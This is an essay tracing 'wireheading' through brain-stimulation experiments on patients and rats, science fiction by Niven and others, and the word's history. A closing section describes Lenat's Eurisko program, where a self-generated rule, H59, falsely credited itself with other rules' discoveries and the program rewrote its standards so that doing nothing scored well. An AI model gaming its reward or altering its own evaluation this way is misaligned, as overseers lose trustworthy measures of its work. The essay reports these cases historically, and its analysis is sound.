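When Heath stimulated the septal area of another patient, a severely depressed woman, she demanded to know what he was doing and said he must have found "some goody place". Jessica Taylor's 2012 student essay, *Wireheading: Towards a Consumer Market?*, repeats the remark from Hooper and Teresi's book. Because the comment was spontaneous and in the patient's own words, it is better evidence of pleasure than any number of presses. In the early 1960s Heath also infused acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other, into the septal region of a woman with epilepsy at least 14 times. She became mildly euphoric within 15 minutes and then had repeated orgasms. This is evidence that activity in the septal region can accompany intense pleasure, but electrical stimulation may not have the same effect, because a chemical acts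 on cells with the right receptors, while a current excites whatever fibres run past the electrode.

### Patient B-19

The patient mentioned most often in later writing on wireheading is a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, report that he had been repeatedly hospitalised for suicidal depression and that they found he had temporal lobe epilepsy. Scientific American, citing Heath's other paper on the case, reports that he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. The army had discharged him after a month for "homosexual tendencies". He told Heath that he thought about suicide every day.

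Heath wanted to know whether pleasurable stimulation could make B-19 heterosexual. He first showed him a pornographic film of a man and a woman, which repelled him. The team then implanted electrodes at more than half a dozen sites and, for limited periods, gave him a button to stimulate himself. On three occasions, he pressed it for septal current 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times. "He protested each time the unit was taken from him," Heath wrote. B-19 reported pleasure, alertness, warmth, sexual arousal and a "compulsion to masturbate".

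The largest count is less spectacular than it sounds, because the patient made the 1,500 presses over three hours. That is 500 an hour, or about one every seven seconds. Olds's rats also pressed 500 times an hour with electrodes in part of the septal area, and 5,000 times an hour with electrodes in the hypothalamus. Taylor's essay gives the patient's rate as 1,500 an hour, three times the actual figure.

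After the stimulation sessions, B-19 watched the film again and became aroused, and Heath noticed him taking an interest in women on the ward staff. With permission from the Louisiana attorney general, Heath then paid a 21-year-old prostitute to spend two hours with B-19 in a laboratory room, with leads running from B-19's head to recording instruments next door. Heath stimulated the septal region during the encounter and reported that B-19 had intercourse and reached orgasm. Heath later claimed that B-19 had a ten-month affair with a married woman and remained heterosexual, but a review of Heath's work has since cast doubt on this claim.

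The New York Review of Books reports the psychiatrist Gregory Berns's point that, with the septal current on, B-19 could probably have responded sexually to anything, so his response showed little about whom he was attracted to. The before-and-after test with the film is also weak evidence, because between the two viewings B-19 had spent time in hospital, away from his usual drugs, with a doctor who plainly wanted a particular result and had some influence over his future. Heath could have run some sessions with a button that delivered no current, or asked someone who did not know the purpose of the study to judge the changes. In *Brain Control* (1973), Elliot Valenstein, the psychologist who had let a rat stimulate itself for 20 days, criticised Heath and Delgado for sloppy and overstated research. In a later interview, he accused Heath of "reading what he wanted into the data".

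According to Baumeister, newspapers and journals praised the Tulane work for almost twenty years, with rare exceptions. That changed in the early 1970s. In May 1972 protesters outside a conference in New Orleans carried signs reading "Stop the Mind Control", and in 1973 a Senate subcommittee on human experimentation summoned Heath to defend himself. Opinion of him is still divided. *In Review*, a notice of Frank's biography in AANS Neurosurgeon, calls him "an incredible pioneer" because he was implanting electrodes years before the first psychiatric drugs. But being early does not make his results sound, and the deaths and injuries among the first series of patients count heavily against the praise.

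### Delgado's counts and the idea of control

To judge how often stimulation is pleasant, a larger group is more useful than a few striking cases. Delgado describes 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease whose doctors stimulated 643 contacts, mainly in the front part of the brain, and sorted the responses.

| Response to the current | Contacts |
|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, a feeling of well-being, perhaps a little sleepy | 360 |
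| Good mood, smiling, slight euphoria, sometimes wanting more | 31 |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, laughing aloud, wanting more | 8 |
| Sometimes pleasant and sometimes unpleasant | 38 |
| "Orgasm", then complete satisfaction for a time | 3 |
| Anxiety, sadness, depression, fear or emotional outbursts | about 200 |

Eight contacts, a little over one per cent, produced the response that resembles the wirehead of fiction. Unpleasant responses were about 25 times as common. At the three "orgasm" points, patients had enough and wanted no more for a while, the opposite of compulsion. The most common effect was a mild calm, which may have come partly from a long, quiet session with an attentive doctor. The figures are for contacts, of which each patient had about ten, so they can't be used to work out how many of the 65 patients felt any of these effects.

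Delgado also describes three of his own patients, all with epilepsy. One, a 36-year-old woman, felt a pleasant tingling down her left side, began to giggle, and finally said she wanted to marry the therapist. Another, aged 30, relaxed, talked more, and kissed the therapist's hands. Both were reserved when interviewed without the current.

The third was an 11-year-old boy, whose case has the best design of any in this early literature. Delgado's team gave him five-second stimulations about four minutes apart, in an order fixed beforehand, while a tape recorder ran and an interviewer sat with him, mostly without starting conversations. The boy had been silent for five minutes when the team first stimulated a point on his left temporal lobe, and he at once exclaimed, "I like those." He said something similar after eight of the 16 stimulations of that point, and never during the 22 minutes in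 which the team stimulated other points. Delgado calculated that chance would produce such a difference between the periods before and after stimulation less than once in a thousand times. The comparison covers only one child and one point, but it is good evidence that he enjoyed the stimulations, because he served as his own control.

Delgado wanted to do more than find places in the brain where stimulation felt pleasant. In the 1960s he stepped into a Spanish bullring and stopped a charging bull by sending a radio signal to its brain, and he later subtitled his book *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. John Lilly, a neurophysiologist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, had gone further in a classified paper of the late 1950s, predicting "push-button" control over motivation and "master-slave controls directly of one brain over another" (Williams 2019, *On ‘modified human agents’*).

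The results in patients do not support this. The current made two women warmer towards the man who happened to be in the room, but it did not implant a plan or an instruction. Lilly described his monkey experiments in far more modest terms. He called places in the brain where a monkey switched the current on "start zones", and places where it switched the current off "stop zones". These names describe what the monkey did with the switch, not how it felt.

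### A pain patient and her dial

The human case closest to the fictional wirehead arose by accident, during ordinary treatment for chronic pain. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, in a nucleus that relays touch and other sensations from the body. She controlled the strength of the current with a dial.

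Soon after the operation she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reprints the clinical description. She found it worked best to run the stimulator continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum and add short bursts at full strength. These aroused her but never brought her to orgasm. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the fingertip that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. She kept using it even though the highest settings gave her episodes of racing heartbeat and other symptoms.

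At times the patient begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. In the last two years before the report, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, and drank water excessively for psychological reasons. She did almost nothing else, and was less active than the stimulated rats.

Tests during stimulation showed that her left side grew weak and lost sensation, her verbal abilities declined while her visual and spatial ones improved, and her cortisol, a hormone that rises with stress, went up. Brain scans showed that both halves of her brain were using more glucose, though the single electrode was in only one half.

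Portenoy and colleagues say that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation". One clear case is enough to support that claim. It can't show how often such addiction happens, because the report doesn't cover the pain patients with similar electrodes who turned their dials as instructed. Taylor notes that the woman had a history of addiction, so she may already have been vulnerable. She plainly enjoyed the sensations at first, but her pleas for someone to limit her access suggest that by the end she was using the stimulator partly against her own judgement.

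### Craving without enjoyment

Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking helps describe her condition, though it came from work on rats and food. Until the late 1980s, Berridge and his colleagues believed, like most of their field, that the two went together. According to the leading account, Roy Wise's, the brain turns dopamine signals into felt pleasure. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge recalls that his own results surprised him and that he had to give up this view.

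The work depended on measuring wanting and liking separately. Researchers measure a rat's wanting by how hard it will work for a reward. They measure liking by watching its face, because rats and some other species respond to pleasant and unpleasant tastes with recognisable expressions. Interfering with dopamine did not change how rats' faces responded to sugar. The wanting circuit uses dopamine, while liking depends on small "hot spots" that respond to the brain's own opioids. *On the physiology of jouissance* (2013) summarises these findings, and *Are wireheads happy?* and other popular essays rely on them.

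In 1991 Berridge and Valenstein applied the method to electrical stimulation. Current in the lateral hypothalamus makes some rats eat. It might do this by making food taste better, or by making the rats want food without improving the taste. Berridge and Valenstein trickled liquids into the rats' mouths with the current on and with it off, and recorded their expressions. If the current improved the taste, the rats should have licked their lips more when it was on. They didn't, and if anything they showed more of the gapes and head-shakes that go with a nasty taste. The current drove the rats to eat food they liked no better than before.

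This is a strong result about food, but it doesn't settle whether wireheading is pleasurable. The experiment measured whether stimulation made a *taste* more pleasant. The current itself might still have given the rats pleasure that did not show in their reactions to sugar.

Berridge and Kringelbach later reread the case of B-19 in this light. He pressed the button hundreds of times and protested when the doctors took it away. The current made him want sex, but pressing the button did not by itself bring him to orgasm. They suggest that the electrode made him want to press again, and made sex and other people more attractive, without giving him much pleasure. The other patients fit this reading well. The narcoleptic man was always building up to something, B-10 was always about to remember something, and the woman with the dial was aroused without release. Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist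 who studied emotion in animals, had a similar view of the medial forebrain bundle. According to Pallikaras and Shizgal's *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022), he took it for the core of a "SEEKING" system, whose activity feels like eager anticipation, and thought that enjoyment of the thing itself arose elsewhere.

A rat experiment gives another reason not to read too much into B-19's score. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used light to activate rats' dopamine cells, at 20 pulses a second for some and 50 for others. The slower rate is close to what the cells do naturally. When every response earned a burst, the 20-pulse rats responded a very large number of times. When a burst required five or ten lever presses on average, they largely stopped working for the light but kept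 working for sugar pellets. The 50-pulse rats kept working for both. The groups had only six and five animals, but the team repeated the main result in new rats. A high count is thus compatible with a weak reward when a single response is enough to earn it. B-19 had little else to do, and the experimenters never increased the small effort needed to get the current.

The rereading discounts B-19's own report of pleasure, and the people who propose it never met him. Heath gives the feelings mostly as a list in his own words, so we cannot tell whether "pleasure" was the patient's word or the doctor's. There is also no record of anyone asking B-19 to rate his enjoyment separately from his urge to continue. Craving explains the pressing without requiring great pleasure, but it does not rule pleasure out.

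The theory of wanting and liking does not require liking to fall as wanting rises. Terry Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more and more sensitive, while liking stays roughly the same. Critics have taken the theory to mean that liking must fall, but Robinson and Berridge reject that reading in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) and agree that there is little evidence that addicts usually come to like their drug less. If the theory is applied to electrodes, B-19 could have enjoyed each press a little and wanted the next one a great deal.

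### Patients who say they are happy

People who think some electrodes do give pleasure can cite better evidence from patients other than B-19. In modern deep brain stimulation, a battery-powered device under the skin delivers regular pulses, usually without the patient doing anything to trigger them. Researchers therefore usually have no count of button presses from which they might be tempted to infer a feeling.

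In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins wrote about such a patient in a paper called "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a title that surprised Lone Frank when she saw it in a medical journal, as she writes in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* Doctors in Germany had put electrodes into the nucleus accumbens of a young man with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. (The nucleus accumbens is a small forebrain region where dopamine fibres end.) They raised the voltage by steps and asked him how he felt. The New York Review of Books gives his answers:

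| Setting | What the patient reported |
|---|---|
| 1 volt | Still sad and anxious |
| 3 volts | "Relatively happy" |
| 4 volts | No anxiety, happiness ten out of ten |
| 5 volts | So euphoric that he felt he was losing control |

The patient asked for four volts, but the doctors refused and set the device at three. Synofzik and his co-authors saw no convincing objection in principle to using stimulation to make people happier. They opposed it for the time being because nobody had shown a benefit, and the operation is expensive and can do severe harm.

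This man seems to have enjoyed the stimulation, not only craved it. He rated his happiness directly, and he preferred four volts to five, so he did not simply want as much as he could get. Unless the doctors hid the setting from him, his ratings may partly reflect what he expected a higher voltage to do, but expectation alone would not obviously make the top setting unpleasant. Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* discusses a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder who felt very happy under stimulation although it did not reduce her symptoms, so her happiness cannot have been relief at getting better.

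An electrode in the nucleus accumbens could affect both wanting and liking, because the dopamine fibres of the wanting circuit end there and one of the opioid hot spots for liking lies in its outer shell. The anatomy therefore does not decide between the two readings. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) also distinguishes the conscious feeling of liking from a core "liking" reaction that may be unconscious. Only a patient's own report bears on the conscious feeling, and an eager doctor can influence that report.

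Sometimes the current seems to change what a person enjoys instead of supplying enjoyment directly. "Mr. B", a 59-year-old Dutchman, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The treatment worked, and some months later he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio. From then on he listened only to Cash, and he never tired of the music while the stimulator was on. His interest disappeared when the battery ran down and returned when the power did. He still had to play the music to enjoy it, whereas a droud supplies pleasure directly. His wife was grateful for his recovery, but she also found him socially inappropriate and said he was "not the man I married".

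When the battery failed, it was possible to see what changed without the current, a test Heath seldom ran. A single case can support a claim about cause if the effect comes and goes with the current several times, and the evidence is stronger if neither the patient nor the observer knows when the current is on. Otherwise, it shows little more than that something is possible. According to Mind Hacks, a 2005 report described a Parkinson's patient who grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation that he got by switching his device on and off. His case shows that a patient can come to enjoy stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, a common target for treating tremor, but not how often this happens or what the same setting would do to anyone else. Heath told Hooper and Teresi that people do not stimulate themselves constantly when they are feeling good, only when they are depressed. Taylor concludes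 from this that healthy people would not become compulsive users, but Heath's patients were all ill, and he had no healthy group to compare them with.

Several teams have stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, the tract that rats work hardest to stimulate, in people whose depression had not responded to other treatment. Pallikaras and Shizgal report that a substantial proportion of these patients had rapid and lasting relief, and that in some cases depression returned soon after the current stopped and lifted soon after it resumed. By 2022, however, the longer randomised trials had not shown a clear difference between real and sham stimulation, and researchers disagree about why.

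Even the patients who recover may not be getting pleasure from the current. Depressed people rate sugar solutions about as pleasant as other people do, but they are less willing to work for rewards and expect less from them. Pallikaras and Shizgal therefore suggest that stimulation may relieve depression by restoring effort and expectation. They propose measuring each of these in patients before and after stimulation begins, or during a pause the patient chooses.

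## Wireheads in Larry Niven's stories and other fiction

Writers imagined machines for direct brain pleasure well before scientists put electrodes in rats' brains. In the 1930s the British novelist Olaf Stapledon described skullcaps that produce "illusory" ecstasies by stimulating centres in the brain, and civilisations that collapse because of them, according to The Next Web's essay *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021). His novel *Star Maker* (1937) includes a planet whose broadcasting authority transmits sensations by radio. Customers there can spend the rest of their lives in bed receiving programmes, while doctors and nurses feed them and massage them in place of exercise.

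The rat experiments made such devices seem like a real prospect. In 1963 Isaac Asimov, writing about the real electrodes, feared an "addiction to end all addictions". In Herbert W. Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage*, from around the same time, people have built intelligent machines to make them as happy as possible. The machines conclude that limbs and organs mostly cause pain and remove them one by one, until only pleasure centres remain. In his 1964 essays, *Summa Technologiae*, Stanisław Lem connected Olds's rats with cinema, pornography and Disneyland. He thought a technological civilisation might withdraw into its own entertainments, which could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

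Stapledon's customers and Franke's remnants have someone to look after them. Larry Niven's addict sits alone in a rented room, and nobody feeds him.

### A dead man in an armchair

Niven's story first appeared as "The Organleggers" in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy*, and became "Death by Ecstasy" in his collection *The Shape of Space* later that year (SF Encyclopedia, "Organlegging"). Organleggers are dealers in stolen human organs, and the later title refers to the death of Owen Jennison. The narrator, Gil Hamilton, is a United Nations police detective who comes to the apartment because Jennison named him as next of kin. The two had mined asteroids together for three years.

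AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page reprints the opening, in which two policemen interpret Jennison's apartment differently. It has no window and holds almost nothing of his. His few clothes are new, and so is everything in the medicine chest. Hamilton objects that asteroid miners own little but guard what they own, so there ought to be a souvenir somewhere. He can't believe that Jennison would have chosen to live there, or that he would have been in trouble on Earth and not phoned. Julio Ordaz, the Los Angeles detective, suggests "delicately" that perhaps Jennison didn't notice his surroundings. A man under current would not care what was on the shelves. Ordaz's explanation is good, and Hamilton has trouble arguing against it because it would account for almost any oddity in an addict's home.

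The corpse's grin seems to support Ordaz's view too, but it isn't evidence that Jennison died in bliss, though he may well have. In Hamilton's narration, which is less romantic about the grin than SFF Remembrance, the body is little more than dried skin over a skull, and any skull appears to grin.

Hamilton turns out to be right that Jennison did not kill himself. Loren, the head of the organlegging gang that Hamilton is already hunting when the story opens, was behind the murder. The wire was a clever weapon because people in 2123 blame addicts for their own condition, so a body with a droud in it is less likely to prompt an investigation than one with a bullet in it. Hamilton investigates only because he knew Jennison.

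Three different people could have controlled Jennison's current: the surgeon who put the wire into his brain, the person who set up the droud, and someone able to pull the plug. The droud is a transformer, so it determines how much of the wall socket's power reaches the wearer. Usually the addict pays for the surgery and does the rest himself. In the alternative to suicide that SFF Remembrance lays out, other people decided everything for Jennison, getting him addicted and hooking him up so that he could not escape. His current continued without any action on his part, whereas a rat had to press for each burst.

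Jennison starved as a murderer's prisoner, so his death is weak support for the idea that a free person with a wire would starve. The apartment had a kitchen alcove, and a supermarket on the third floor delivered whatever tenants ordered by phone. If he had been free to get up and had starved anyway, he would have done something that the experiments with rationed food never showed. Niven's later stories do treat self-neglect as the usual way an addict dies, and that claim goes well beyond the laboratory evidence.

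Niven explains wireheads by referring to the rats, which in his version press the lever until they die. A reader named Gideon, who says he has discussed these stories with Niven at length, comments under the review that Niven liked to take an idea from a science magazine and build a story on it. Gideon is talking about organ transplants, but the rats would have suited the same habit. One of the wilder rumours was that a dolphin had "delighted himself to death" overnight in a pool with the switch connected. The Next Web attributes the death to a seizure, more likely caused by John Lilly's use of a hammer to insert the electrode.

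Starvation also makes the wire easy to condemn. A reader can be horrified by Jennison's death without deciding whether there is anything wrong with the pleasure itself. A 1975 philosophy paper removed starvation from the case by imagining warehouses of people lying in cots under "pleasure helmets", and then a better helmet that could also simulate writing a symphony or meeting God. The paper found nothing to object to. Stapledon's bedridden customers also raise the question of what is wrong with the pleasure when nobody starves, which a murder story can leave unanswered.

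### The tasp, and addiction by force

In Niven's novel *Ringworld* (1970), a device called a tasp stimulates the pleasure centre of another person's brain from a distance, without surgery. Nessus, a two-headed alien from a cowardly species, carries one on an expedition to an enormous artificial world. He uses it on a fellow traveller, Speaker-to-Animals, who belongs to a warlike species resembling large cats and has become a threat to the mission.

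Speaker could prepare himself to resist pain, and being hurt by an enemy would not disgrace him. The tasp instead makes him happy, and he has to fear that after enough doses he would want the next one badly enough to obey whoever held the device. Nessus can therefore restrain him by threatening more pleasure, much as another captor would threaten more pain.

Most uses of the tasp in Niven's future are pettier. Someone hides behind a tree in a park, waits for a stranger who looks miserable, and gives him a few seconds of joy. This is illegal on most worlds, and Niven's characters regard it as a violation if the other person has not agreed to it. The victim is physically unhurt and would probably say that he enjoyed it, so the wrong must lie in the lack of consent. Rat experiments could not raise the question of consent, and in Heath's experiments on patients it was mixed up with injuries and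 the hope of treatment. The tasp involves neither, and it works without an electrode in the brain, which Delgado needed to stop his bull.

In "The Defenseless Dead", a Gil Hamilton story from 1973, Niven again writes about wireheading by force. Organleggers kidnap the heir to a fortune and his sister. According to doc.surf's summary of the story, the brother comes back with slight changes of personality, and the sister in a catatonia that doctors cannot cure. Her captors had stimulated her brain for weeks, until she could not function without it. The brother's body now holds the brain of a leading organlegger, and his sister would have been the person most likely to notice. The stimulation leaves her unable to expose him, but unlike Jennison she is still alive when the current stops. Niven invented her collapse, or at least took little of it from Olds's first lever-pressing rat, which soon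 went to sleep when the current stopped.

### Louis Wu and the people who cannot resist

Louis Wu, the human hero of *Ringworld*, is addicted to wireheading when the sequel, *The Ringworld Engineers*, opens. The sequel was first published in 1979, when the magazine *Galileo* began serialising it and Phantasia Press, a small publisher, brought it out as a book. Some reference works date it to 1980, when the trade edition appeared.

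The Hindmost, a member of Nessus's species, kidnaps Louis for a second expedition and counts on the wire to keep him obedient. This is the tasp's method, used on a man who already has a socket in his head. The plan fails because Louis gives up the current. He seems to be the only addict in this cycle of stories who recovers, and Niven attributes his recovery to willpower. The pain patient with the dial had begged other people to limit her access, whereas Louis's captor would have been glad to keep supplying him. Although his recovery makes a satisfying plot, it isn't evidence of how often a person in that position would manage to quit.

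The novel also gives the fullest account of current as a business. A drug dealer's customers must keep coming back, but someone who sells the wire performs a single operation, after which the customer needs only household electricity, which costs next to nothing. The seller can't raise the price later, so nobody grows rich from the addict's craving, and the police can't stop his supply without cutting off his electricity.

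People in Niven's future eventually stop trying to suppress the wire. At first their societies treat it as a scourge, because users stop working and die of neglect. Some generations later, they consider it a mixed blessing. It has drawn in people who would otherwise have drunk, gambled or taken drugs. These people die more slowly under the wire than they would have from the older vices, and they tend not to have children. By Louis's time, after about eight hundred years of this, far fewer people are susceptible to any such habit.

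That is an argument from natural selection, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose one person in five is susceptible to the wire, susceptible people have half as many children as everyone else, and every child takes after its parents in this respect. The susceptible share would fall from 20 per cent to 11 per cent in one generation, to 6 per cent in the next, and to about one in 4,000 after ten. Eight hundred years is long enough for thirty generations.

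Niven's argument depends mostly on the assumption that children inherit their parents' susceptibility. If susceptibility comes mainly from grief, poverty or chance, addicts can die childless for centuries without making later generations less vulnerable. The argument also requires some people to be immune. The rat experiments are weak evidence for this, because the rats that went on eating had their electrodes in different places, and nobody showed that they had stronger characters. A wire placed in the best site might addict nearly everyone, leaving hardly anyone for selection to favour. Louis is also a difficult case for the theory, because he becomes addicted after eight centuries of this selection, though the fact that he also gets free may count in Niven's favour.

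The idea reverses an older fear. The Victorian biologist Ray Lankester studied a parasitic barnacle that begins life with a head and segments, attaches itself to a host, and turns into a shapeless sac. He wondered whether people in comfortable industrial societies were becoming "intellectual barnacles" too. J. B. S. Haldane repeated the warning between the wars. For both of them, ease makes a species degenerate, whereas in Niven's future it kills the people who cannot handle it and leaves the species tougher. Lem's sealed-off civilisation has no such way to recover. Niven's version is somewhat callous, since it treats a great many deaths as a public benefit and the dead as people who were going to fail at something anyway. The same attitude let Jennison's killers expect to get away with his murder.

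### A seizure that pays, and a burglar who interrupts

Other novelists gave control of the current to someone or something other than the user. In Michael Crichton's *The Terminal Man* (1972), surgeons put forty electrodes into the brain of Harry Benson, who has violent seizures. A small computer inside his body detects the start of a seizure and sends a pulse to stop it. The pulse also stimulates a pleasure centre, so Benson's brain is rewarded each time a seizure begins and starts to produce more of them. The pulses come closer together until they can no longer prevent the seizures.

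This is reinforcement in the strict sense, with a seizure in place of a lever press. It works without Benson craving the stimulation or deciding to do anything. He agreed to the operation, but neither he nor the surgeons meant to reward his seizures, and once the process starts, no one chooses the dose. The treatment was supposed to make him safe, but it makes him more dangerous rather than passive, and other people get hurt.

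Spider Robinson's "God Is an Iron" is closer to Niven's stories. Author Wars' *God Is an Iron* entry gives its first publication as the May 1979 issue of *Omni*. The title is a pun on the idea that if someone who commits a felony is a felon, a God who commits irony must be an iron. Robinson built the story into his 1982 novel *Mindkiller*. A man breaks into a New York apartment in 1999 and finds a woman with a wire running into her skull. *The Future's Right Around the Corner* (2020), a review of the novel, describes her as connected in a way that will eventually kill her. He nurses her back to health and admits that he is a burglar when she asks how he came to be in her apartment.

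Jennison's death was a murder made to look like suicide, but Karen put herself under the current and meant to die. Robinson asks why someone would want that, which Niven's characters rarely ask about an addict. Her recovery also differs from Louis Wu's, because it starts when the burglar, Joe, unplugs her without her permission, and it continues with weeks of care. She would have died if he had cared only about respecting her choice. Using a tasp on a stranger in the park is wrong because it ignores what the stranger wants. Joe's rescue also ignores what Karen wants, but few readers will wish he had left her to die.

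Wireheads are "the new junkies" in the publisher's description of Robinson (2007), in *The Lifehouse Trilogy*, and Karen sets out to bring down the people who sell the equipment. Niven's sellers would be hard to bring down because they are small operators who lose their customers after one sale, but Robinson gives Karen a larger target. The trail leads to Jacques, an electronics genius who, as Kirkus Reviews put it in 1982, can erase memories or bring on "the enslaving brain-ecstasy from a distance". When another character refuses to join his conspiracy, Jacques wipes his memory. In the novel, the technology behind a private vice has become a way to govern people, roughly as Lilly had predicted in his classified paper.

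| Story | Who decides on the wire | Who controls the current | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Death by Ecstasy" (1969) | Jennison's killers | The killers | He starves |
| *Ringworld* (1970) | Nobody; the tasp needs no wire | Nessus | Speaker is kept in check |
| *The Terminal Man* (1972) | Surgeons, with Benson's agreement | A computer, set off by his own seizures | More seizures and violence |
| "The Defenseless Dead" (1973) | Kidnappers | The kidnappers | Catatonia when the current stops |
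| *The Ringworld Engineers* (1979) | Louis Wu | Louis, and then his captor | He gives it up |
| *Mindkiller* (1982) | Karen | Karen, until the burglar intervenes | She recovers and hunts the sellers |

In half of these stories, the victim chose neither the device nor the dose. Karen fits the picture of the wirehead as a person who picks pleasure over life, and Louis fits it for a while. Other people wrongly believe that Jennison fits it too.

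### How old the word is, and what else it has meant

The Next Web and many other accounts say that Niven coined "wirehead" in "Death by Ecstasy", but they usually don't support the claim with a quotation. In the opening chapter, Niven uses the term "current addict". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, which dates words by the earliest printed use its contributors have found, lists "organlegging" under 1969 but does not list "wirehead" under that year or any of the next three. SF Encyclopedia likewise credits Niven with "organlegging", beginning with this story.

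The word's absence from the dictionary does not prove that Niven wasn't using it in 1969, because contributors may have missed it or never written an entry. But they evidently took vocabulary from his fiction of that year, and "wirehead" would have been an appealing word to include. The summary of "The Defenseless Dead" calls the kidnapped sister a "wirehead", in quotation marks, which suggests that Niven may have been using the word by 1973, although a later summariser could have supplied it. He certainly uses it in *The Ringworld Engineers*. Three years after that, Kirkus Reviews still put "wireheading" in quotation marks and explained it in brackets, so general readers could not yet be expected to know it. Niven created the character in 1969 and is very probably the source of the name, but the year the name appeared is less certain than most accounts suggest.

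Computer people also used "wirehead" for an expert in hardware or local networks. According to the Jargon File's entry for *wirehead*, such a network expert may be very good with software too, but can always handle the equipment and can improvise a missing part from spare resistors. The entry describes the link with the science-fiction addict as only probable. This caution is sensible because English speakers readily add "-head" to the name of an obsession, and engineers who worked with cables all day could have arrived at "wirehead" without having read Niven.

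Bruce Sterling used "wirehead" in his Shaper/Mechanist stories of the 1980s for people who join their minds to computers or other machines. There were already words for that idea; the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates "jack in", meaning to connect one's brain directly to a computer, to 1970. Sterling's wireheads might have much the same socket in the skull as Niven's, but they receive information through it and are in touch with more of the world than ordinary people are. Jennison's droud supplied only current, and he was cut off from the world.

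## How the word came to be used of machines

None of the wireheads in these stories is a machine. The computer inside Harry Benson delivers pleasure, but it has no score of its own to raise. By 1983, though, a real program had produced a rule that gained credit for work it had not done, and in 2001 a writer on AI applied Niven's word to this behavior.

### The rule that took the credit

The program was Eurisko, written by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford. One of his earlier programs had explored mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Lenat built Eurisko to find better heuristics, in mathematics and other fields. According to the Eurisko entry on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, he left the program running each night and checked its results in the morning, sometimes removing errors and unpromising rules.

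Eurisko stored what it knew as records with labelled slots. One slot, Worth, held a number up to 1,000 that rated how useful the item had proved. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* gives an example from Traveller, a science-fiction game for which Eurisko designed battle fleets. The Energy Gun started with a Worth of 500 and eventually fell to 100. Another slot, My Creator, held "Lenat" in every record at first, but as Eurisko invented new concepts, more and more of these slots held the name of the heuristic responsible.

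Heuristics were records too, each with its own Worth, and a heuristic could alter other records. That made the following sequence possible.

1. A heuristic proposed a conjecture, and Eurisko listed the heuristic as its discoverer.
2. If the conjecture proved valuable, the Worth of its discoverers went up as well.
3. Eurisko used heuristics with a high Worth more often.
4. A heuristic called H59, which Eurisko had generated itself, waited for conjectures of high worth and added its own name to their discoverers.
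5. H59 shared in the credit each time, and its Worth climbed almost to the maximum.

If ten heuristics make one good conjecture each, H59 has ten successes on its record and each of the others has one, even though H59 proposed none of the conjectures.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) reprints Lenat's account. Lenat and his colleagues were excited to see one of Eurisko's own rules score so highly, but at first could not tell what it was doing to earn the score. Then they noticed that it "put its own name down as one of the discoverers" of conjectures made by other rules. This was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have altered any safeguard in it. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it.

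*Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes Lenat on another failure, in which he found Eurisko "dead" some mornings. During the night it had changed its standards so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, so it could meet those standards by doing nothing.

The two failures differ in what the program altered. H59 falsified the records Eurisko used to calculate a rule's worth, so it is a case of input tampering, like the robot that covers its camera. In the overnight failure, Eurisko rewrote the standard itself and the whole program then sat idle, which is closer to Niven's addicts. H59 did not make Eurisko idle, but it raised only one rule's score and did not help the search. This is presumably why the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, called it a "parasite" in 2008. Nothing in Lenat's account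 suggests that H59 looked ahead. Eurisko generated many rules and its scoring happened to favour this one, much as Benson's implant favoured seizures.

The retellings of H59 go back to Lenat and differ slightly, though the trick is the same. In his version the rule credits itself with conjectures, whereas in LessWrong's it lists itself as the creator of other useful rules. Eurisko's source code turned up in public archives in 2023 and was running again the following year, so someone could now try to reproduce the trick.

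### Wireheading as human bliss

In the 1990s the word was in use among transhumanists, people who hope to improve human nature through technology. There it referred to happiness. The philosopher David Pearce published an essay on his site wireheading.com in 1999, *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, and went on revising it. (One surviving copy quotes a remark that the Dalai Lama made in 2005, so its wording may not be the original.)

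Pearce wants to abolish suffering by changing our genes so that people are born with a much happier temperament. He calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". He therefore sees the wirehead as a caricature and wants to dispel it, because people who hear of a proposal for lifelong happiness think of a rat pressing a lever and recoil. The essay is about what animals and people feel and what they ought to want.

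Pearce made the caricature more vivid than the experiments justify. He calls the rat a "wirehead", says it presses up to 10,000 times an hour, and ends its story with "death from inanition, self-neglect and immunological collapse". (Inanition is exhaustion from lack of food.) He also writes that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres "never palls", which is not true of Olds's rats with septal electrodes. Some later writers on AI read his site and repeated the story of the dying rat.

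### The "wirehead AI" of 2001

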